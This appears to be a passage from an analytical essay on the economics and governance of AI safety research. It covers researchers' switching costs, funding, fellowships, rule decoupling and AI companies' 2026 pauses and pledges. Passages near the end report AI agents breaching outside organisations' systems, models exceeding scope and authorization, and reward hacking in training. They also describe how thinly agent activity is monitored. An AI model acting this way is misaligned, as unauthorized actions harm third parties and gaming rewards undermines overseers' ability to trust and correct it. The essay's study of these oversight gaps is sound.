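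| | Student, present topic | Student, safety | Professor, present topic | Professor, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit from papers | 40 | 30 | 150 | 90 |
| Salary or grants | 90 | 90 | 600 | 300 |
| Computing power | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Job prospects | 30 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Switching cost | 0 | −25 | 0 | −150 |
| Total | 170 | 155 | 850 | 340 |

The student expects four papers if she stays on her present topic and three if she switches to safety. A good research job would be worth an extra $100,000 to her, and she thinks her chance of getting one is 30 per cent if she stays and 50 per cent if she switches. Switching would delay her graduation by half a year, at a cost of $25,000.

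Overall, she would lose $15,000 by switching. A fellowship that pays $15,000 and provides $12,000 of computing power would make the switch worthwhile, and so would a 70 per cent chance of the job. She might also switch without either if she were willing to give up $15,000 to work on the problem she considers most important.

The professor would lose $510,000, and because she has tenure, she would gain nothing from better job prospects. She will probably stay where she is even if she cares much more about the problem than the student does, so her staying is weak evidence about what she believes.

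It would cost her less to give the next free place in her group to a student who wants to study reward hacking. If that is one place in five, she loses a fifth of the difference in the first four rows, or $72,000, and the new student has no old project to abandon. A funder could pay for that place at a fraction of the cost of converting the whole group. If many professors did this, the number of safety papers would rise without a fall in papers on other subjects, as has happened at the main conferences.

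These totals are averages, and a student near the end of her funding may care more about the risk of having every paper rejected. If each of her first two safety papers has a 25 per cent chance of acceptance, the chance that the conference rejects both is 56 per cent. Acceptance depends partly on luck. In 2014 the organisers of the conference now called NeurIPS sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected 57 per cent of the papers that the other had accepted.

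### How much money moves a scientist

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Harvard economist Kyle Myers measured how scientists respond to targeted calls by the US National Institutes of Health, which offer grants for research on a subject the agency has chosen. He found that it takes a substantial amount of money to get scientists to change direction even slightly.

A funding call's similarity to a scientist's earlier work mattered much more than the amount of money offered. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of an article it published, being in the top percentile for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

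The general finding that it is expensive to get scientists to switch topics is much safer than any estimate of the price. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes a draft abstract in which moving a scientist by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, illustrates a fairly small change with a scientist who develops a vaccine against one virus and then moves to another virus, keeping the same research animal and approach. He also gives $1 million a year, but describes the award as only about 65 per cent larger. An extra $1 million would quadruple a grant of about $333,000 a year, but would add 65 per cent to one of about $1.5 million, so the two descriptions can't fit the same grant. The published abstract gives no dollar figure.

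Switching research topics is probably easier in machine learning than in fields like biology. A biologist may need new animals and equipment, whereas someone who moves from image generation to reward hacking can keep her computers and much of her code. She still loses some of her reputation and her sense of which experiments will work.

Myers's result also creates a problem for funders of safety research. If a foundation issues a call on reward hacking, most applicants will be researchers already doing similar work, such as reinforcement learning specialists. They need the least money to switch topics because they have the least to change, and some may reword their abstracts and change little else. The foundation can check for this by comparing each proposal with the applicant's earlier papers, but if it insists on a real change of direction, it will probably get fewer applicants or have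 to pay more.

The effect of a grant may not last. Dinerstein reports that many scientists returned to their old interests when the award ended, although this is a second-hand summary of a draft. In the published article, however, Myers found that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research.

### Why cautious topics pay

Even if switching topics were easy, a researcher who wants a steady publication record would have reason to stay close to what others have done. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans analysed about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013 preprint, published 2015). They treated two chemicals as linked once both had appeared in the same article. A "repeat" paper contained only known links, a "new" paper added at least one link between known chemicals,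 and a "jump" paper introduced a new chemical.

Repeat papers received 8.38 citations on average, new papers 11.00 and jump papers 12.90. These averages leave out projects that never led to a paper. To compare the strategies properly, one has to multiply the average citations by the chance of success:

expected citations = chance of publication × average citations if published.

A new project therefore matches a repeat project only if it succeeds at least 76 per cent as often (8.38/11.00). For a jump the figure is 65 per cent. If nine out of ten repeat projects lead to a paper, at least 69 per cent of new ones must do the same to match them. Foster and colleagues had no data on failed projects, but they judged that risky projects were unlikely to do so well and concluded that caution was the better way to collect citations.

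Some scientists take the risk anyway. Prize winners introduced new chemicals more often than typical scientists, and Foster and colleagues suggest that the hope of exceptional recognition sustains such work. More opportunities alone didn't seem to encourage risky work. Between 1983 and 2008, the number of unexplored links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones, yet scientists' mix of strategies hardly changed.

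Safety projects vary in how likely they are to produce a paper. Once a benchmark for reward hacking exists, testing the latest model on it will probably produce one, while working out how to detect a system that hides its goals is much less predictable. The incentive to choose predictable projects, which keeps people out of safety research, may therefore also lead newcomers to its most established topics.

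#### When persistence stops paying

Machine learning is one field in which continuing with the same research put researchers at a disadvantage. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012, just before deep learning took over the field. They compared the text of each researcher's new papers with that of their earlier ones and scored the similarity from 0 to 100.

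From 2013 onwards, when a researcher's similarity was ten points higher, they published about 0.3 more papers a year at these conferences, but their citation rank was about two percentile points lower. Previously successful researchers adapted more slowly. Bao and colleagues compared each researcher with themselves over time and adjusted for the influence of collaborators, but researchers chose their own topics, so something else could explain part of the pattern.

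The effect on citations is small, and a professor may reasonably stay with her old subject to publish more papers. Deep learning is also only loosely comparable to safety, because it displaced older methods throughout the field, whereas safety accounts for about 8 per cent of conference papers. A researcher who expects safety to become as central as deep learning has a selfish reason to switch early, but that expectation may be wrong.

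### What machine learning rewards

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues annotated 100 highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS, half from 2008–09 and half from 2018–19, for the values each paper appealed to. Performance appeared in 96 per cent of the papers, generalisation in 89 per cent and novelty in 77 per cent. Only 15 per cent explained how the project connected to a societal need, and 1 per cent discussed how it might do harm.

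A student who models her papers on the highly cited ones that Birhane and colleagues studied will learn to report a better score and leave out what could go wrong. But they studied only highly cited papers, so they couldn't show that leaving out potential harms leads to more citations. Papers with few citations may have discussed harms just as rarely. The sample also ends in 2019, before most of the growth in safety research.

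The share of these papers with an author from a company rose from 24 to 55 per cent over the decade, which gives companies' preferences more weight. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers papers on generative AI published by five large AI companies and six leading US universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. That category includes privacy and bias, so it is much wider than the definition behind the conference figures.

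The companies' influence was mostly in alignment and in testing models before release. Universities produced most of the research on ethics and bias. Only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers dealt with uses and problems that Strauss and colleagues considered high-risk, such as medical advice and misinformation.

One of these categories, which covers behaviour such as sycophancy, persuasion and reward hacking, bears directly on misspecified objectives. After dividing the credit for joint papers, Strauss and colleagues found just six papers in it from companies and 16 from universities, about 0.4 per cent of each group's output. Their keyword search of titles and abstracts will have missed papers that describe the same problems in other words, but the companies don't seem to have neglected the subject more than the universities did.

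Joining a company can bring a researcher much more recognition. OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations and Anthropic's 131, compared with 22 for the universities. Part of this gap reflects whom the companies hire and how much computing power they have, so a student who joins one can't count on a similar increase in her own citations. She might not be able to publish at all. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the number of public papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding research back for competitive reasons.

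Companies also compete for people who make models more capable. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses while recruiting for its superintelligence work. Even if very few people received such an offer, no safety fellowship pays close to that amount.

### Where the money for safety came from

Dedicated funding for AI safety began on a small scale. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published Russell's open letter, awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, most of it donated by Elon Musk. The average grant was about $190,000, enough to fund a student or a postdoctoral researcher but not to rebuild a professor's research group. About 300 groups had applied, more than the money could support.

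For the next several years the largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Governments and AI companies began funding safety work on a larger scale in 2023. The table lists some of the main commitments.

| Year | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | About $7 million | 37 research projects |
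| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $5.6 million | Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $30 million over three years | General support for OpenAI |
| 2023 | US National Science Foundation, with philanthropic partners | $20 million | Research on the safety of learning systems |
| 2023 | OpenAI | $10 million | Grants for research on aligning superhuman systems |
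| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | About $40 million | Technical safety research in 21 areas |
| 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and partners | £15 million | The Alignment Project, a research fund |
| 2026 | The same fund, with OpenAI and Microsoft as new partners | £27 million in total | First grants to 60 projects |

The amounts aren't strictly comparable, because some are plans, others are awards, and the two UK figures describe the same fund as it grew. The table also leaves out funding for research inside organisations, which can be much larger. For example, the UK government gave an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which employs its own researchers.

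It can be hard to tell from a funding announcement how much research on a particular problem it will pay for. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to two areas, health and "AI resilience". It didn't say how the money would be divided, and resilience can include much besides work on systems with the wrong objectives.

#### Fellowships

Fellowships help people switch to safety work more directly than most grants do. MATS, a programme that started in 2021, pairs people who are new to AI safety with experienced mentors for about three months. It has recently offered a stipend of about $15,000 and $12,000 of computing power. The stipend and computing power changed the student's decision in the example, but the mentor may be worth more to her than either.

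Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months and has paid $3,850 a week, with about $15,000 a month for computing power. The company says that more than 40 per cent of the first fellows later joined it full-time. In 2023 OpenAI offered doctoral students one-year fellowships worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. Programmes like these reduce the time researchers lose to learning the field and improve their chances of getting a job in it.

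MATS reports that about 80 per cent of its earlier alumni work on AI safety. Many of them would have done so without the programme, since applicants already want to do this work and the programme accepts only a small share of them. Comparing people who just got a place with people who just missed one would give a better estimate of the programme's effect. If 80 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second were in safety research three years later, the programme would have added about 20 people for every 100 places.

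### Whether dedicated money caused the growth

Most of the recent growth in safety papers at the main machine learning conferences came from outside the dedicated safety community. In 2019, 56 per cent of those papers had a link to a known safety organisation, fellowship or funder. By 2026 the share had fallen to 16 per cent, or 150 of the 954 papers whose text the compilers could retrieve and search.

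If the same proportion holds for the 45 missing papers, safety papers linked to the dedicated organisations grew from 0.2 to 1.3 per cent of all conference papers, while those without a link grew from 0.15 to 7.0 per cent. If every linked paper disappeared from the 2026 conferences and nothing else changed, safety's share would fall only from 8.3 to 7.1 per cent.

The search missed some links because it covered only the first page and part of the acknowledgments. The compilers estimate that it missed about 10 per cent of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure from 150 to about 167, or 17.5 per cent, which changes little. More seriously, the search could find only organisations on the compilers' list, so a safety grant from a national science agency may not count if the agency isn't listed.

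However, some of the 150 papers received no philanthropic support, since the list includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Across all years, about 600 of roughly 2,300 safety papers had any link, and only 120 credited Open Philanthropy.

MATS, a three-month fellowship programme, was the leading organisation on 48 papers, more than any other. Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, had 46 and Google DeepMind had 42. The compilers assigned papers more generously to organisations that aren't companies, so the order means little, but it is still striking that a fellowship is in the same range as a large industrial laboratory.

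#### The timing

The timing also counts against dedicated funding as the main cause. By 2022, seven years after the first grants, safety papers were still only 1.0 per cent of conference papers. The share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, too soon for the new funding of 2023 to have had much effect. The National Science Foundation made its first awards under the new programme in autumn 2023, and OpenAI opened its fund that December. The last of the three conferences closed its 2024 submissions in May, so recipients had very little time to hire anyone and finish a paper.

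The FTX Future Fund had committed about $160 million to various causes, including AI safety, before the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it collapsed in November 2022. If dedicated funding had been driving safety papers at conferences, their growth should have slowed over the next year or two, but it accelerated. This makes a strong dependence on philanthropy less likely, though the evidence is imperfect because other funders replaced some of the lost grants and ChatGPT was released the same month.

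#### What acknowledgments don't show

Funding can lead to papers that never mention it. Suppose a foundation pays for a student in 2017, and by 2024 she is a professor with four students whose papers credit only the university. Other researchers may use a benchmark from her thesis. Deep learning made many technical methods of the 2000s obsolete, but people whom grants had brought into the field could keep working in it, so training may have been the most lasting use of early funding.

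An investigator could test this by checking the backgrounds of the people who wrote the unlinked papers. If a third of them had once held a safety fellowship or studied under someone who had, dedicated money would deserve much more credit than the acknowledgments suggest. If hardly any had, any influence the money had on these papers would have to come through the ideas and tools it paid for.

Acknowledgments can also make funding look more influential than it was, because a researcher who would have written the paper anyway will still thank the foundation that paid for her computers.

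### When alignment became useful to companies

A more likely cause of the recent growth is that some safety research became commercially valuable. InstructGPT and ChatGPT showed that people preferred a model trained to do what they wanted, so companies had a reason to hire researchers who knew how to train one. Strauss and colleagues note that applied alignment research helped make Anthropic, OpenAI and their products prominent.

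The student in the example shows how this could increase the number of papers without any help from a safety funder. Once she believes that alignment research gives her a 70 per cent chance of a good job, she switches to it, and her paper credits only her university. The timing also fits, since a project started after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would probably have been published in late 2023 or 2024.

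Commercial demand can explain much of the new research, but not all of it. Alignment training, red-teaming, safeguards and adversarial robustness together account for 1,240 safety papers, or 53 per cent of the total over all years. These subjects help to sell products, because companies need models that follow instructions and are hard to trick into embarrassing answers. But the largest single subject is interpretability, with 28 per cent, and it has had far fewer obvious commercial uses. Curiosity, concern about safety or the arrival of models that anyone could download and inspect are better explanations for the interpretability research.

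The effect of demand must also have been mostly indirect, because Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together had authors on at most about 10 per cent of safety papers. The companies may have influenced the rest through the jobs they offered and the models they released, but nobody has asked the authors why they chose their topics.

The cause of the growth matters because customers pay only for safety they can notice. A company loses business if its coding assistant deletes a customer's files, so it will pay to prevent that. It has less reason to study a flaw that pleases customers, such as flattery, or one that might appear only in much more capable systems. In Russell's terms, market incentives omit some of the same variables as an AI system's objective. If companies' needs drive most of the growth, the number of safety papers can rise while research on those variables remains scarce,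 and dedicated safety funding is most likely to add something there.

### Whether funders narrow the agenda

Philanthropic funding reflects the opinions of donors. Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives and an ideology of existential risk have together shifted research towards the model itself and away from harm to people who use AI products today. They say this ideology reached universities partly through the Center for Human-Compatible AI, whose launch Open Philanthropy funded.

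The grant probably supported an existing agenda more than it created one, since Russell had set out his argument two years earlier. But funders didn't pay for a centre for every researcher with an argument about AI safety. A student who came to Berkeley in 2017 to work on AI safety would have found a well-funded group working on Russell's version of the problem, and perhaps no equivalent group working on another version.

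Philanthropic funding is also very concentrated. In the count, 120 papers credit Open Philanthropy, ten credit the Long-Term Future Fund, the next largest philanthropic funder, and eight credit the Future of Life Institute. If one foundation loses interest in a subject, researchers working on it may have nowhere else to apply. Researchers who know this may avoid proposals that its staff would dislike, even if the staff never reject a proposal because they dislike it.

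However, 120 papers are only about 5 per cent of the safety papers whose text the compilers could retrieve, so one foundation can't have decided what most of the field works on. Its 2025 call was also broad, covering 21 areas. Research without philanthropic support is open to outside influence too, because companies and government agencies have their own preferences. The same applies to the critics, since Strauss and colleagues belong to a project on the harms of AI's "unrestrained commercialization", and the foundations that pay for it presumably share that concern.

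The objection is strongest for subjects with little commercial value. Hardly anyone publishes on control at the main conferences, for example, so a single funder's view of which methods are promising could decide what gets tried. A funder could reduce this risk by setting aside part of its budget for proposals outside its list of areas and letting researchers who disagree with it choose which ones to fund.

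## Making the concern part of rules and routines

A rule can keep people working on reward hacking after a foundation loses interest or a manager who cares about it leaves, because the rule applies to whoever has the job next. But plenty of rules change nothing. In the invented department, for example, all 110 researchers followed the rule by writing a paragraph about their project's objective, then carried on as before.

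### What a rule needs to change work

Suppose an AI company requires its teams to test every new model for reward hacking before release. To affect what customers get, the rule needs

- a point at which the work can stop,
- a named person who decides whether it stops,
- a cost for ignoring the rule, and
- a check by somebody outside the team.

Test results that arrive a week after the release come too late to stop it. If "the team" decides, each member can assume that somebody else has read the results. The outside check and the penalty for ignoring a rule depend on each other, because people are penalized only if somebody notices.

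Suppose a team gains $10 million by skipping the test and releasing a month early, and loses $40 million if an auditor finds out. Skipping the test pays unless the auditor catches more than a quarter of such cases. If the auditor checks only one release in ten, the penalty has to exceed $100 million to deter the team. Many people follow rules because they agree with them, but a company needs the rule mainly for people who disagree with it, or who agree but are under pressure to meet a deadline.

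### Ignored rules and ineffective rules

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why organisations adopt rules that hardly affect their work. Schools, hospitals and companies depend on outsiders who expect them to have certain policies and departments. Having these makes an organisation look legitimate, whether or not they are useful. If a policy would interfere with daily work, the organisation can adopt it formally without changing how the work is done, which is called decoupling. Managers then tend to avoid inspecting the work closely and trust their staff to do it sensibly.

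This can happen without anyone being dishonest. An AI company may set up a safety committee because its customers expect one. The committee may work hard, while engineers who have never met its members decide what to train.

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, people don't follow the rule. In means–ends decoupling, they follow it, but this does little to bring about the intended result. Bromley and Powell thought means–ends decoupling was becoming more common because outsiders demand so much evidence of compliance. Such demands make a rule harder to ignore without making it effective.

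Stricter enforcement helps when a rule is ignored, for example when a company's teams skip half of its tests for reward hacking. If the teams run every test but the scores are a poor guide to how the models behave in use, the rule is ineffective, and stricter enforcement only makes staff spend more time on useless tests. The company may then advertise the good scores, which amounts to safetywashing.

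### How advice on recombinant DNA gained force

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because the resulting microbes might be dangerous. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could proceed if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which probably made agreement easier.

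This was only advice until June 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines based on it. Scientists now needed approval before starting certain experiments. A committee at their institution reviewed the plans, and the NIH supervised the riskier work. Institutions that broke the guidelines could lose their NIH money.

In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to treat two patients abroad without his university's approval. As a penalty, he lost several grants and had to resign as head of his division.

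The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA didn't bind companies that took no NIH money, although many said they would comply. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that applied the guidelines to everyone in the city. Frontier AI labs resemble those companies, since they have no large research grant to lose. A funder could require university groups to look for flaws in their training objectives, but pressure on a lab would have to come from others, such as legislators, insurers or big customers.

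Asilomar is good evidence that a rule tied to funding changes what scientists do. It is poor evidence that such a rule prevents disasters, because there may never have been one to prevent. The NIH began to relax the guidelines within a few years, as scientists came to think that most of the experiments were much safer than they had feared.

### When a good checklist stopped working

The surgical safety checklist has 19 items that the operating team goes through aloud, such as confirming the patient's identity and the planned operation. Haynes and colleagues tested it in eight hospitals around the world and reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009. Before the hospitals introduced the checklist, 1.5 per cent of 3,733 patients died. Afterwards, the death rate was 0.8 per cent of 3,955 patients. The rate of major complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent. The trial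 had no comparison hospitals, so something else may have caused part of the improvement.

Ontario then told its hospitals to use a checklist and to report publicly how often they used it. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 100,000 operations in 101 hospitals before the change with a similar number afterwards. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study was large enough to show that a reduction of more than about 20 per cent was unlikely, so it practically rules out the halving that the eight hospitals had seen.

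The hospitals reported using the checklist in more than 90 per cent of operations. Lucian Leape, a physician who helped found the patient safety movement, thought the likely explanation was that they hadn't really used it. In that case staff were ignoring the rule, ticking the boxes but skipping the conversation. Another possibility is that surgical teams in Ontario already did most of what was on the list. Their patients' death rate before the change was less than half the starting rate in the 2009 trial, so there was less room for improvement.

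Results from South Carolina suggest that commitment matters. In the 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.4 to 2.8 per cent between 2010 and 2013, while the rate in 44 other hospitals didn't improve. But hospitals that complete a voluntary programme may be better at improving in general.

Ontario's compliance figures couldn't show whether people ignored a rule or the rule didn't work. Somebody had to watch in the operating theatre to find out. When an AI company announces that it ran all its safety evaluations, outsiders have about as much information as Ontario's health ministry did.

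### Impact statements in machine learning

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement about its broader impact, including possible harm. Birhane and colleagues examined highly cited papers published no later than 2019 and found that hardly any discussed harm, so the rule changed what authors wrote almost at once.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of about 300 statements, which varied in how specific they were and how much uncertainty their authors admitted. Ashurst and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion of the statements.

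NeurIPS required papers to include a statement about their consequences for society, but the rule gave people little chance to stop research or its publication. Authors wrote the statement when they submitted the paper, after finishing the research. The organisers told them that a paper couldn't be rejected solely because of its statement, and authors who foresaw no consequences could say so. A separate ethics review did stop a handful of papers. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist.

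Most authors therefore followed the rule without changing their projects. Writing the statement may have influenced what some of them worked on next, but nobody seems to have measured that.

At Stanford, researchers moved the same exercise to the start of a project. Applicants for certain university grants must describe the risks their project poses to society and satisfy a review panel before they receive the money. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and 58 per cent of the applicants surveyed said that it had influenced the design of their project. Some may have said so out of politeness, but the review did come early enough for applicants to change their designs.

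A requirement can also be too easy to meet. Requiring alignment papers to discuss their limitations would change little, because most already do. Navaie scored eight alignment papers on whether they gave a structured account of the remaining uncertainty, with figures for the remaining risk, and they scored close to zero. A conference that required such an account would make nearly every author do something new.

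### Two promises by AI companies

#### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to align systems much smarter than people. It promised the team, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date". Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI broke up the team and said it would integrate the work into its other research.

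Fortune magazine reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the matter. They said managers had repeatedly turned down its requests, and nobody had made clear how to calculate the 20 per cent.

How the share is calculated makes a big difference. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and tripled its total every year. If the team got 20 units each year, its share would be 20 per cent in the first year and less than 1 per cent in the fourth. If the 20 units had to last four years, the team would start with 5 per cent. Either way, OpenAI could have kept its promise while using almost all its new computing power for something else.

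Even with a clear definition, the promise lacked most of what a rule needs. OpenAI did not have to stop any work if the team received too little computing power, and no outsider checked how much it got. The people who divided up the computing power also had products to launch. OpenAI did get bad publicity and lose staff as a result, but only after the team had gone without.

#### A pledge to pause

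Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing the training or release of more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready. The company removed this pledge in February 2026, and it no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety plans, risk reports and outside review.

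Defenders of the change argue that if one careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace of development. They also think some of the old requirements made staff spend time on compliance that did little for safety, a problem called means–ends decoupling. Critics reply that a report can describe a danger without stopping anyone from training the next model.

Anthropic could always revise the policy, so the pledge depended on the company's willingness to keep it. Dropping a promise it might not have kept makes the policy more honest, but also removes a standard outsiders could have held the company to. Nobody outside the company had the power to block the change.

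### What the companies did after the 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta breached the systems of outside organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If incidents turn a concern into a working priority, we would expect companies to have given something up in response.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. A significant number of other projects had to wait until they met a stricter security standard, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. According to Fortune (2026), it also introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't resolve the alert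 in that time, the monitoring triggers an automatic pause, so pausing doesn't depend on a busy manager's decision.

After another incident in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. Late that month it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". This is close to Russell's concern about objectives that leave something out.

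In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had paused external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models. It also stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train, for several weeks.

The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing most new features. The move began in April, three months before the company disclosed any breach, after its security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the move together with the pauses, so readers could easily mistake it for a response to the same events.

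Anthropic had also acted on reward hacking before the incidents became public. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after noticing signs of it. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because staff could no longer keep up with flawed environments.

A company can act on warning signs that the public never sees, and some of the most costly measures of 2026 can't have been a reaction to the July disclosures. The incidents are a likely cause of the later measures, although the lab employees' July letter may have contributed.

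### Which changes lasted

By early December 2026 most of the pauses were over.

| Measure | What became of it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Lasted two weeks | Constellation Research |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | Bloomberg |
| Anthropic's paused training environments | Most were running again by 31 August | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's reassigned engineers | Most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer | Anthropic |
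| Anthropic's stricter rules for training environments | Still in force at the end of August | Anthropic |

OpenAI's largest run restarted on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. The September pause lasted 11 days, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports, and training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

Changes to equipment and procedures lasted longest, probably because a pause costs a company more every day, whereas a monitor or a blocked connection costs little to keep. A short pause can still be worthwhile if staff use it to build something permanent. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar point on X, saying that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay.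 The article also reports that several leading safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and expresses doubt that the efforts will survive market pressure.

Outsiders also hadn't confirmed that all the repairs worked. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones that affected safeguards already in use, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that neither organisation had verified the fixes.

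#### A stopping point that stopped little

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, rates a model "Critical" if it can, for example, carry out new attacks on well-defended systems with hardly any human direction. The policy calls for halting further development of such a model until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI gave a model this rating for the first time on 1 September, to GPT-6 Astra. Eight weeks later it released a second Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to paying ChatGPT users and set the developer price at half that of its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

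OpenAI gave Terra the protections it had built for Astra, and nothing suggests that it broke its rule. But specifying a safeguard is much easier than proving that it works, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has done enough. The rule reduced the danger quickly if the safeguards are good, but OpenAI can also follow it fully with safeguards that don't work.

#### A delay without a rule

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier model development to projects such as alignment. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety hadn't improved enough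 by January.

Nine months after giving up its pledge to pause, Anthropic was therefore delaying a model for safety reasons, though no rule required it to. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that, before its shares began trading in November, the company warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's announcement, so investors don't seem to have been alarmed, although new shares often move sharply for other reasons.

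Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR had estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a company working at double speed would do as much in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to do in 92 weeks.

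Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones. This measure is smaller than the delay but may prove more durable, because it doesn't require a new decision each time, and whoever runs the company next year could decide against another delay.

### The White House accord

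On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary one-page agreement at the White House. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), they agreed to set up internal controls on their models and an internal team to make sure the controls work, to use an outside auditor, and to form an independent board committee. The committee is supposed to read the audits and see that the company fixes any problems.

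The accord provides for an outside check and specifies which body must act on it. But it has no formal enforcement mechanism, and none of its four layers requires a company to stop training or to hold back a model that fails an audit. The companies also hire their own auditors, who may not want to lose a client.

At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that the companies would have the internal team and the auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the January date. Dates make it possible to check whether a company has done what it promised, which was hard with OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge.

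Breaking the accord could also come to carry a penalty imposed from outside, much as happened with the advice from Asilomar. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. If a company told customers that it had the promised controls when it didn't, the commission might treat that as deception, though nobody has tested this yet.

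Even a board committee with real power needs to know what is happening inside the company. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that senior people still make the most consequential decisions at the labs, such as whether to release a model. But people check very little of what AI agents do inside the companies. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. A named person can therefore be responsible for a decision without being able to check the facts behind it. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report to the government under a common standard, because each company now chooses what to disclose and uses its own measures.

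### A short audit

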